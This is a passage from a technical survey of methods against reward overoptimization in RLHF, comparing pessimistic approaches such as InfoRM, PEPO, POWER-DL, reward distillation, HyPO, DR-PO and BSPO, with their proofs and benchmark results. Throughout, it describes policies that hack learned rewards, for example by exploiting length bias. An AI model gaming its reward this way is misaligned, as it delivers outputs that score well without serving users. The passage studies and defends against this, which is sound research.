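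Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data and the TL;DR dataset. They report that their uncertainty estimate, U, tracked the gap between learned and gold reward, and that their policy did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also penalize distance, but first change the representation in which they measure it. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short code z. Training pushes the code to retain information that predicts the labels and to discard other information about the text. The penalty on a response grows with its Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses:

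distance = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes of the supervised fine-tuned model's responses. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where those responses hardly vary. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking were consistently outliers by this measure, while normal responses after training were not.

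They prove that penalizing this distance is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of codes. The formula matches Zhang and colleagues', except that Σ replaces M. But Σ describes the starting model's responses, not the ones labelers compared, so the distance measures uncertainty about the reward only to the extent that the two sets of responses coincide. The equivalence also holds only within the code, and training may discard the information needed to detect a flaw if the labels contain no sign of it. If length predicts the labels, it counts as relevant and can stay in the code.

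With GPT-4 as the judge, Miao and colleagues report better win rates than with a standard reward model, and a further gain from the distance penalty. The distance may be at least as useful for detecting overoptimization as for penalizing it. If the codes follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so developers can calculate how unusual each response is. They can track the share of responses with a probability below 1% and stop training when that share rises. This requires no gold reward, which developers outside an experiment don't have.

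### Building caution into the reward model

Some recent work changes how the reward model learns, so that PPO needs no separate uncertainty term. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compute the reward from a small number of non-negative factors and learn a probability distribution for each factor instead of a fixed value. Each response activates only a few factors, and the training objective discourages using many factors overall. This is meant to keep the reward model from relying on incidental features, which addresses errors that ensemble members share more directly than adding members does. They report less overoptimization than with strong baselines. The method is Bayesian and is not derived from a coverage theorem. To train it on a language model, they replace the exact distributions, which cannot be computed,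 with simpler approximations.

Hahami and colleagues describe the approach in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta et al., 2025) as a pessimistic objective for the policy based on preferences, in contrast to fine-tuning the reward model. Such an objective could avoid assuming that a single reward function explains the labels. But if preferences can be circular, Huang and colleagues' impossibility result rules out a single-policy guarantee.

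*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the boldest claim about the KL penalty, that a pessimistic reward model can make it unnecessary. Its method, PET, fine-tunes the trained reward model to be pessimistic before PPO maximizes it. In the experiments, PPO without a KL penalty overoptimized the original reward model but found a good policy with the pessimistic one. That policy was far from the reference policy in KL divergence, so a strong KL penalty would have excluded it.

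This is what the theory would predict for a reward that never overestimates a policy, because the proof of the single-policy guarantee doesn't use a KL penalty. But fine-tuning a neural network on some responses does not ensure that its scores are low enough on all the others, so the method does not guarantee the condition the proof depends on. The result also differs from that of Coste and colleagues, who still found overoptimization when they used pessimistic ensembles without a KL penalty. PET's results show that a large KL distance does not always mean a loss of quality, but they are not yet a reason to drop the KL penalty when developers cannot independently check the policy's answers.

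## Can pessimism work when the preference data came from other models?

Developers can make preference training pessimistic without knowing which models wrote the responses. In tests on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, two methods built for this situation, PEPO and POWER-DL, mostly beat DPO and χPO. But the proofs for PEPO and POWER-DL do not cover the exact procedures the researchers tested. There is some evidence that the source of the data matters for χPO, which did about as well as DPO on responses from the starting model but clearly worse on responses from other models.

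### When the penalty measures the wrong distance

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair. Many public datasets don't fit this assumption. For UltraFeedback, four language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. The usual version of the dataset keeps the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and one of the others as the rejected response. Some of the models were proprietary, so nobody outside the companies can look up how likely they were to give a particular answer.

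Write π_data for the unknown mixture of models behind a dataset. The reward error of a policy then depends on how well π_data covers it:

C_data(π) = average, over the responses of π, of π(y | x) / π_data(y | x)

χPO penalizes the ratio of π to the reference policy π₀ instead. If π₀ and π_data differ, the penalty can be largest for the responses with the most data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, simulated a small case of this kind, with no prompt and three responses. The last two columns give the coverage coefficient of a policy that always chooses the response in that row:

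| Response | Average reward | Probability in the data | Reference probability | Coefficient from the data | Coefficient from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00025 | 25 | 4,000 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.00025 | 1.1 | 4,000 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.9995 | 33 | 1.0 |

B is the best response and has by far the most data, but the reference policy almost never gives it. With the simulation's β of 0.001, χPO's ideal policy chooses B only 12% of the time, even if training has learned the average rewards exactly. Dividing β by ten would let the policy choose B but would also weaken the penalty's protection. DPO failed in this simulation for a different reason. Few comparisons involved A or C, so it could overestimate them. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO beat DPO.

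Barla and colleagues argue that DPO with an SFT loss also loses its guarantee when π_data is unknown. That seems too strong, because the preferred responses in the dataset can still serve as the baseline. RPO's bound does depend on the comparator's KL distance from the reference policy, so a poor match weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

### Splitting the data and taking the lowest probability

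Barla and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating uncertainty from disagreement, as reward ensembles do, but without training a reward model. Their method, PEPO, has three steps:

1. Split the comparisons into L parts of equal size.
2. For each part, train a separate LoRA adapter on the same frozen model, using the loss − log σ(implicit reward difference + λ), where λ is positive.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L adapted models gives it, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

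The shift λ makes each member of the ensemble slightly cautious, because a smaller reward difference is enough to explain the same label. In the theory, λ depends on the number of comparisons. If a response won 3 of 4 comparisons against another, λ lowers its estimated chance of winning from 75% to 3/6, or 50%. If it won 300 of 400, the estimate falls only to 300/402, or 74.6%. In the experiments, λ was 0.1 for every pair, and changing it made little difference.

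The third step provides most of the pessimism. Suppose there are two members and three responses:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest | PEPO probability | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.325 |

Member 1 favors B and member 2 favors C, but neither favorite has support from the other half of the data. PEPO chooses A 78% of the time, although A is neither member's first choice. The full rule also adjusts each member's probabilities by a factor that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale. It calculates this factor from other responses to the same prompt in the data. A new prompt has no such responses, so the example omits the factor.

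A language model has too many possible responses to add up the lowest probabilities over all of them, so the third step needs a sampling method such as rejection sampling. The system draws a response from member 1 and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability member 1 gives it. It would accept A 87.5% of the time, B 9% and C always. Overall, it would accept 45% of draws, which is the sum of the lowest probabilities, so it would need about 2.2 draws per answer on average.

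With real models, the acceptance rate fell toward zero as training continued and the members became less alike. Generating and judging answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU, even with a limit of about 16 attempts per answer. The faster alternative applies the rule to one token at a time. It takes the lowest probability that any member gives each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. With this version, which Barla and colleagues used for their main results, the same evaluation took about an hour and a quarter.

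### What the PEPO theorem covers

The proof relies on the parts of the data being independent. Each member has some chance of underestimating how often one response beats another, so with enough members at least one of them probably does, and the lowest value is then safe. The theorem covers the tabular case, which has a finite list of prompts and responses and learns about each one separately. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it says that with high probability

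shortfall ≤ √( C_data(comparator) · e^R · (number of prompts) · (number of responses)² / n )

Here the shortfall is measured in reward minus the KL penalty, R is the largest possible reward, and n is the number of comparisons. This single-policy guarantee doesn't require knowing π_data or the coverage coefficient. When the coefficient is unknown, the bounds for χPO and RPO grow faster with it than this one does, but they depend less on the number of responses.

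The bound is not useful in practice for a language model. UltraFeedback has about as many prompts as comparisons, so the number of prompts divided by n stays close to 1 even as such a dataset grows. The number of possible responses is also enormous. A useful bound would have to account for what a model learns about one prompt from another, which the tabular case excludes.

The theorem also requires far more members than the two to four used in the experiments. The chance that all L members overestimate a given pair is at most e^(−2L/7), which is 42% for three members. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, the formula requires 51 members for 95% confidence of avoiding this on every pair.

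One step of the proof assumes that each member can reproduce the win rate of every pair in its data, which appears to require an extra condition. A policy with one probability per response can't always do this. For example, if by chance A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A in the data, no set of probabilities fits all three results.

The theorem doesn't cover the tested sampler either. Barla and colleagues prove that the token-level rule is at least as pessimistic as the original, but their bound for it contains an error term that they don't limit. Excess pessimism can build up over a long response. Suppose two members alternate between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 over 100 tokens, with one giving 0.9 whenever the other gives 0.8. Both assign the same probability to the whole response. The token-level rule uses the lower value, 0.8, for every token, so its result before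 rescaling is about 360 times lower. In addition, the main experiments always chose the most likely token under the combined rule, whereas the theory describes random sampling from the combined policy.

### PEPO in practice

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, starting from three fine-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion, Yi-34B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of its starting model. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and leveled off when the ensemble had three members for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members made the smaller models worse because each member had less data. They report that PEPO also improved on DPO with Yi-34B.

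They compared PEPO with other pessimistic methods on two of the models. The table gives win rates in percent at each method's best epoch, with standard errors over prompts:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO + SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO's lead over χPO is about two and a half standard errors in both rows. But every run used the same random seed, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs. PEPO also benefited from a search over ensemble sizes, while the other two methods have only a single value listed for each setting.

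A larger uncertainty is how much of the gain comes from pessimism. Combining several models can improve answers even without it, as Coste and colleagues found for Best-of-N. The experiment with rejection sampling also suggests this. Because the strict rule was so slow, Barla and colleagues replaced the lowest probability with the members' average minus 0.1 standard deviations. In the example above, this gives A a probability of 39%, hardly more than the plain average. In their comparison, this near-average version had a higher win rate than both DPO and token-level PEPO. It also generated text differently from token-level PEPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reducing pessimism. An ensemble that simply averages its members would have been a valuable baseline.

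The language model experiments also don't show that PEPO did better because other models wrote the data. Showing this would require a second set of runs on responses from the starting model, and the team made that comparison only in the simulation with three responses.

PEPO's training overhead is modest. Each adapter adds about 0.5 to 1.5% to the number of parameters, and each member trains on only its share of the data. With four members on four GPUs, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6, for about the same total computation. The lasting overhead is at generation, when every member has to process every token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single trained model, so developers can't use its output as the starting point for another round of training.

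### Two ways for unlucky labels to do harm

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian at Meta also considered data from other sources. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking, both caused by responses that appear in too few comparisons. In Type I, a poor response wins by luck, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good response loses by luck, and training makes it less likely, even though the starting model already favored it.

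Type II matters most when a strong model trains on a weak dataset. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three responses where the starting policy is already the best available. DPO has at least a 10% chance of lowering that policy's reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many comparisons the dataset contains. The same holds for DPO with an SFT loss, and for IPO and χPO over a range of settings. A single-policy guarantee doesn't protect against this, because the starting model may be better than any policy that the data cover well.

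Their method against Type I, called POWER, keeps the worst-case reward function of Liu and colleagues' objective but removes the reference policy. In place of the KL penalty, it adds a bonus for weighted entropy:

H_w(π) = − sum over responses of w(y) · π(y | x) · log π(y | x)

Ordinary entropy, with every weight equal to 1, is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. POWER sets w(y) to 1 divided by the length of the response in tokens. With the preferred responses as the baseline, the objective leads to this loss:

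loss = − log σ( β [ a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) + 1/length(y⁺) − 1/length(y⁻) ] ) − ηβ · a(y⁺)

Here a(y) is the average log probability per token. The first term resembles DPO without a reference policy, and the second is an SFT loss. The length terms are tiny for ordinary responses. They add 0.005 when the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200.

The KL distance in RPO's bound can be enormous if another model wrote the good responses. POWER removes the reference policy, so its bound instead contains the comparator's weighted entropy, which is at most the logarithm of the product of the maximum length and the vocabulary size. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 19. Unlike PEPO's guarantee, POWER's covers general classes of reward functions. But like RPO's, it applies to the original worst-case objective, which the training loss matches only under further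 conditions on the reward class.

POWER doesn't prevent Type II reward hacking, and in the constructed case its policy still falls short by more than 0.2. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore let the labels change during training, which gives the full method, POWER-DL. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded preference. At every step, the label moves a fraction γ of the way toward the value at which the pair would stop changing the model. If the recorded labels for a pair all agree, this value is the model's current probability for that preference.

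How far the model's preference shifts depends on how fast it learns relative to how fast the label moves. Suppose the model starts with no preference between two responses and every label favors the first. In the simplified equations that Rashidinejad and Tian analyze, if the model learns ten times more slowly than the label moves, its preference for the first response ends at 51%. If it learns ten times faster, its preference ends at 84%, and if 100 times faster, at 97%. The model learns faster from pairs that appear often, so it follows well-supported preferences and mostly ignores rare ones.

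The analysis assumes that the same pair can appear many times, but in most language model datasets each pair appears once. The method can detect good coverage there only if updates from other, similar pairs move the model in the same direction. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't address it. The proof also covers the changing labels without the SFT loss, so no single theorem applies to all of POWER-DL.

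### POWER-DL against 13 other methods

The tests compared POWER-DL with DPO and 12 other methods, all using Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In the "base" setups, the researchers fine-tuned a model themselves and then trained it on an existing dataset, either HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 comparisons or UltraFeedback with about 61,000. In the "instruct" setups, Meta's chat model generated several responses to each of the same prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores in percent. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, also averages log probabilities over tokens and uses no reference policy, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

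| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.02 | 33.41 | 4.76 | 33.41 |
| DPO | 18.52 | 40.87 | 22.53 | 44.20 |
| DPO + SFT loss | 18.33 | 39.85 | 19.11 | 45.98 |
| χPO | 11.06 | 42.10 | 13.16 | 44.25 |
| SimPO | 25.35 | 43.23 | 24.38 | 43.24 |
| POWER | 29.57 | 43.52 | 23.72 | 46.93 |
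| POWER-DL | 31.52 | 47.16 | 27.00 | 48.97 |

The χPO row is the best available evidence that the mismatch matters in language models. χPO scored 7 to 9 points below DPO when trained on existing responses, but slightly above it when trained on the starting model's own responses. This is consistent with the chi-squared penalty holding the model back from good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the starting models also differ between the two kinds of setup, and a weak starting model may need to move further than χPO allows.

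POWER-DL scored highest in all four columns. Its lead over DPO runs from 4.5 to 13.0 points, or roughly two to six standard errors with 805 prompts. Part of this lead probably has nothing to do with pessimism, since SimPO also gained 6.8 points over DPO on the existing HelpSteer2 responses, where POWER-DL's lead was largest. The changing labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points to POWER.

POWER-DL outperformed the other methods with few exceptions, though Rashidinejad and Tian say it did so consistently. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, χPO led by one point in one setup. A few methods also scored higher than POWER-DL on AlpacaEval in one setup before the correction for length.

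The math results are closer to a test of Type II, since they show whether training damages abilities the starting model already has. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 1.0 to 13.7 points below the starting model, and DPO scored 4.6 points below in its worst setup. POWER-DL ranged from 0.6 points below to 7.1 above.

### Matching a family of reward models

A third approach brings back the explicit reward model but keeps DPO's simple training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a reward model r̂ and then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences:

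loss = ( [ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) ] − implicit reward difference )²

This loss has a finite target for the implicit difference. If the reward model assigns a difference of 2, the loss is lowest when the implicit difference is also 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference. With one label per pair, the DPO loss instead keeps falling as the implicit difference grows. Because this loss uses no labels, the responses can come from any source, and the developer only has to score them once before training.

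Fisch and colleagues prove that if r̂ were the true reward, the policy minimizing this loss would also be the best policy for the RLHF objective. The result requires every possible response to have some chance of appearing in the data, though that chance need not be known. It also assumes, in effect, unlimited data, so it gives no bound for a finite dataset.

To add pessimism, they use a family of reward models and look for the policy whose worst-case improvement over the reference policy, across the family, is largest. They turn this into a loss that trains the policy to match whichever reward model is easiest to match, plus a penalty γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π) that keeps the policy from giving very low probability to the reference policy's responses. The derivation swaps the maximization and minimization, as RPO's does, which can change the answer when the family is finite.

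An example with two responses shows this. Suppose that the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, and that one reward model gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, while the other does the reverse. The best pessimistic choice is to stay at the reference policy. But under their theorem, the best policy is the one that fits one of the two reward models. With β = 0.5, such a policy gives one response a probability of 88%, and if the other reward model is right, its average reward is 0.38 lower than the reference policy's. The penalty in the training loss can pull the result back toward the reference policy, so the practical method may do better than this.

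For their main test, Fisch and colleagues deliberately introduced a length bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences in TL;DR, then used it to relabel the data and to serve as the judge. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs with a clear difference in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small version of PaLM 2.

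When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. The best method was usually distilling an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the KL(π₀ ‖ π) penalty to DPO without distillation did not match the distillation methods. Here too, much of the benefit seems to come from something other than pessimism, in this case the reward model's finite targets.

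The ensemble worked because its members erred in different directions. When the training data favored short summaries, the policy often ended up matching a reward model whose data had favored long ones. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no gain, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' findings on errors that all members share. But the researchers knew the bias and built the ensemble around it, so the test shows only that a family of reward models can protect against a bias that developers have already identified.

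On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat the supervised fine-tuned model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble method won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%.

### What each method assumes about the source

| Method | Assumption about who wrote the responses | Scope of the guarantee |
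|---|---|---|
| χPO | The reference policy wrote both responses | General policy classes |
| RPO | The data cover a baseline for which samples exist, such as the preferred responses | Worst-case objective; the loss only under a convexity condition |
| PEPO | Any source, with independent labels in each part | Finite lists of prompts and responses |
| POWER | As for RPO, but with no reference policy in the bound | Worst-case objective; the loss only under further conditions |
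| Reward distillation | Any source that could produce every response | True reward known, unlimited data |

PEPO and POWER both have single-policy guarantees, so both still need coverage. Their guarantees depend on the models that wrote the responses, and when those models are unknown, a developer can't calculate the coverage coefficient. The guarantee may still hold, but the developer can't tell how good a policy it guarantees.

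## Can poor coverage be repaired by sampling from the model or staying within the data?

Sampling from the model during training can stop it from drifting toward responses that nobody compared, but it adds no information about how good those responses are. In 2024 tests on models of up to 11 billion parameters, training on the model's own samples mostly worked better than DPO-style training on a fixed dataset, even with the same labels. In a 2025 test, a method that kept the model to text resembling the preference data avoided the overoptimization seen in ordinary RLHF. The proofs behind these methods guarantee less than the experiments show, because they either require very broad coverage or apply only to the learned reward.

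Researchers call training "online" when it uses responses the current model has just generated, and "offline" when it uses only a fixed dataset. RLHF is online in this sense even if its reward model was trained on old labels.

### What the DPO loss leaves unchecked

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the coverage that DPO and RLHF need. They measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all responses, whereas the coverage coefficient uses the average. Coverage is "global" if this largest ratio stays below some constant for every possible policy, which requires the reference policy to give every response a reasonable probability.

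They prove that DPO needs global coverage, using a case with three responses and no prompt. The reference policy never gives the third response. In a simple version, it gives each of the other two half the time, and both have a true reward of 0, so the ideal policy is the reference policy itself. Another policy gives the first two responses 45.2% of the time each and the third 9.5%. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward is −0.01 for both covered responses, an error of 0.01. The difference between the two rewards is exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. Yet the policy's KL distance from the reference policy is infinite, because it sometimes gives the third response.

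The third response can have a probability of 1 − e^(−error/β). With β = 0.1, this is 39% for an error of 0.05 and 63% for an error of 0.1. Earlier examples showed that DPO can favor responses outside the data. This example is stricter because it assumes that the implicit rewards of the covered responses are nearly correct in absolute terms, which the DPO loss does not ensure.

The infinite KL distance makes the failure look worse than it would be in a real model. Song and colleagues measure performance as reward minus the KL penalty, and only the penalty is infinite. The true reward falls by at most 9.5% of its range in the first case. Language models also give every response some probability, so the distance would be finite. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, the distance would be about 6.3 and the penalty 0.63.

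### Why RLHF needs less coverage

RLHF estimates its KL penalty on the model's own samples. If the model starts giving the third response, that response appears in the samples with a very large probability ratio, and the penalty lowers its probability again.

The proof compares the RLHF policy with the reference policy, whose KL distance is zero. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference policy can raise the reward by at most 2R. The KL penalty cannot exceed that gain, so the KL distance is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs coverage only for policies within this distance. RLHF's shortfall is then at most a constant times the reward error times the largest probability ratio among those policies.

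Part of the advantage comes from assuming bounded rewards. A reward model with unlimited output could rate the third response so highly that no penalty would offset the rating. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded.

Even with bounded rewards, the guarantee is weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL distance can reach 20, and a policy at that distance can make one response e²⁰ (about 485 million) times more likely. The bound is then useful only if the reward error is below a billionth. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially, and they conjecture that covering the best policy alone is not enough for RLHF because the KL penalty is too weak to produce pessimism. Huang and colleagues made the same criticism of the KL penalty.

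The three-response case also assumes that the first two responses reveal nothing about the third, whereas a real model generalizes. Suppose the responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the first two. The labels show that the second is better than the first by 4.5, and the features imply that the third is better again by the same amount. DPO then correctly moves probability to a response outside the data. (Song and colleagues print the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.)

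They simulated both situations. With 100 responses described by 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of them, DPO and online training both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. With 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data had no information on whether those responses were good. Global coverage of responses is therefore a worst-case requirement, and the coverage DPO needs in practice depends on how well the model generalizes.

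### DPO with a penalty on fresh samples

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues derived from this analysis, adds the missing check to DPO:

HyPO loss = DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labeled pairs. It then generates responses to some prompts and uses their probability ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL distance. The new responses need no labels, and training needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO uses. In DPO, β acts only on the responses in the data, while λ acts on the responses the model generates.

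Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR with Pythia models. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did and won more often. Its lead in win rate is about two standard errors for the smaller model and clearer for the larger one. Over five epochs of training, HyPO's KL distance also grew less than DPO's, but Song and colleagues did not report how summary quality changed over those epochs.

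For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the starting model scored 26.0%, DPO 28.4% and HyPO 30.7%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so HyPO's lead over DPO could be due to chance. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. GSM8K fell by about one point under both methods.

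Song and colleagues report that HyPO's win rate on TL;DR is below the published PPO result for a similar setup, though they did not run PPO themselves. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one. If so, controlling the KL distance recovers only part of the benefit of RLHF.

### Starting from partial responses

PPO normally generates each response from the beginning, so it rarely practices continuing a good response whose opening the model seldom produces. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, address this with a method called DR-PO:

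1. Train a reward model on the preference data.
2. Pick a response from a dataset and cut it off at a random token.
3. Let the current model complete it, and score the result with the reward model.
4. Update the model with PPO or a similar algorithm, then repeat.

A language model can easily restart from the middle of a response, because this only requires adding the partial response to the prompt. The dataset in step 2 needs no preference labels.

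The guarantee has this form:

shortfall ≤ ( √C₁ + √C₂ ) · reward error + value error + optimization error

C₁ is the largest probability ratio for the comparator, and C₂ is the largest for any policy within a certain KL distance of the reference policy. Chang and colleagues describe the result as matching any policy that the data cover, but it would be a single-policy guarantee only if C₂ were small. Their settings allow a KL distance of about 10¹³ at every token for 53-token summaries, rewards between 0 and 1, a ratio of 10 for the comparator and a target shortfall of 0.1. That distance includes any policy a language model could represent, so in practice this is an all-policy guarantee. Resets reduce the value error, which comes from misjudging how well a partial response will turn out, but they do not correct errors in the reward model.

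Chang and colleagues tested DR-PO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each method with summaries written by people:

| Method | Win rate (%) | KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6 ± 0.2 | – |
| DPO | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 37.3 ± 2.0 |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5 | 16.3 ± 1.5 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 0.8 |

PPO beat DPO by about 10 points at less than half the KL distance, as the coverage analysis would suggest. The comparison is not fully controlled, because DPO trained on the preference pairs while PPO and DR-PO trained on a separate set of posts with human-written summaries. DPO's win rate is 8 points higher here than in Song and colleagues' test of the same model size, so absolute figures from the two studies are not comparable.

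DR-PO gained another 8 points over PPO. In the theory, the partial responses come from the reference policy, but in this experiment they came from human-written summaries. PPO did not use those summaries during reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from training on good human-written openings. In a single-seed test, the win rate rose unevenly from 60.7% with no resets to 68.5% when every generation started from a reset.

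The gain carried over to news articles, where the DR-PO model trained on TL;DR won 12.0% of comparisons, compared with 8.5% for PPO and 6.0% for DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DR-PO also beat the other methods at model sizes from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Keeping to supported text

HyPO and DR-PO measure distance from the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which instead checks whether a response resembles the reward model's training text. BSPO gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in that text. A token is "supported" if its predicted probability is above zero. In practice the threshold is 0.0001, because a neural network's predictions are never exactly zero.

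PPO trains a value network to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. BSPO changes the target for this prediction:

target value = the usual PPO target if the latest token is supported, and −15 otherwise

The model learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while rewards for responses made only of supported tokens stay the same. Reward ensembles and KL penalties, by contrast, also lower the scores of some well-covered responses.

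Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, each update improves the policy until it has the highest learned reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens. Unlike a single-policy guarantee, the theorem contains no bound on the true reward and no term for the amount of data. It protects true quality only if the reward model is accurate on supported text.

They checked this during three ordinary PPO runs by comparing the reward model's preferences with those of a gold model. On supported responses, the two models agreed in 72 to 76% of pairs, about as often as on the reward model's test set. On responses with an unsupported token, the two models agreed in only 58 to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is fairly direct evidence that a measure of coverage can predict where a reward model fails. But unsupported responses became more common as PPO continued, so the averages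 may partly reflect how PPO seeks out responses that the reward model overrates.

Support is also a much weaker requirement than a small coverage coefficient. A response of 100 tokens, each with a predicted probability of 0.01, counts as fully supported, although its total probability is only 10⁻²⁰⁰. BSPO would not penalize a policy that always gave this response, even though the policy's coefficient relative to the predicted distribution would be 10²⁰⁰.

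The main experiments used Alpaca-7B as the policy, a gold model of 8 billion parameters, and three reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion. With all three reward models, BSPO's gold reward kept rising during training and ended higher than that of any other method. The other methods were PPO with and without a KL penalty, PPO with a cap on the learned reward, and two pessimistic ensembles of four reward models. Most of these methods overoptimized. BSPO also reached KL distances at which the gold reward of runs with a KL penalty had already begun to decline, which suggests that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

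In a further test, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model of 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback's original labels and used GPT-4o as the judge. These are win rates against the starting model in percent:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The learned reward rose throughout for all three methods, but only BSPO's win rate rose with it. The table lists one run per method, so PPO's 4-point decline may be partly noise. Noise is less likely to explain BSPO's final lead of nearly 15 points over PPO.

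### The same loss with different samples

PPO and DPO differ in more than where their responses come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the other differences by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Both started from the same pairs, labeled by a gold model of 11 billion parameters. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a proxy preference model, which then labeled fresh pairs from the policy. The proxy and the policy each had 770 million parameters.

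Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally a higher win rate at the same KL distance. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline runs covered several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting, so better tuning does not explain the online advantage.

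Offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the original pairs correctly, compared with slightly under 50% for online policies. The online policies still wrote better responses, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor measure of the quality of what a model generates.

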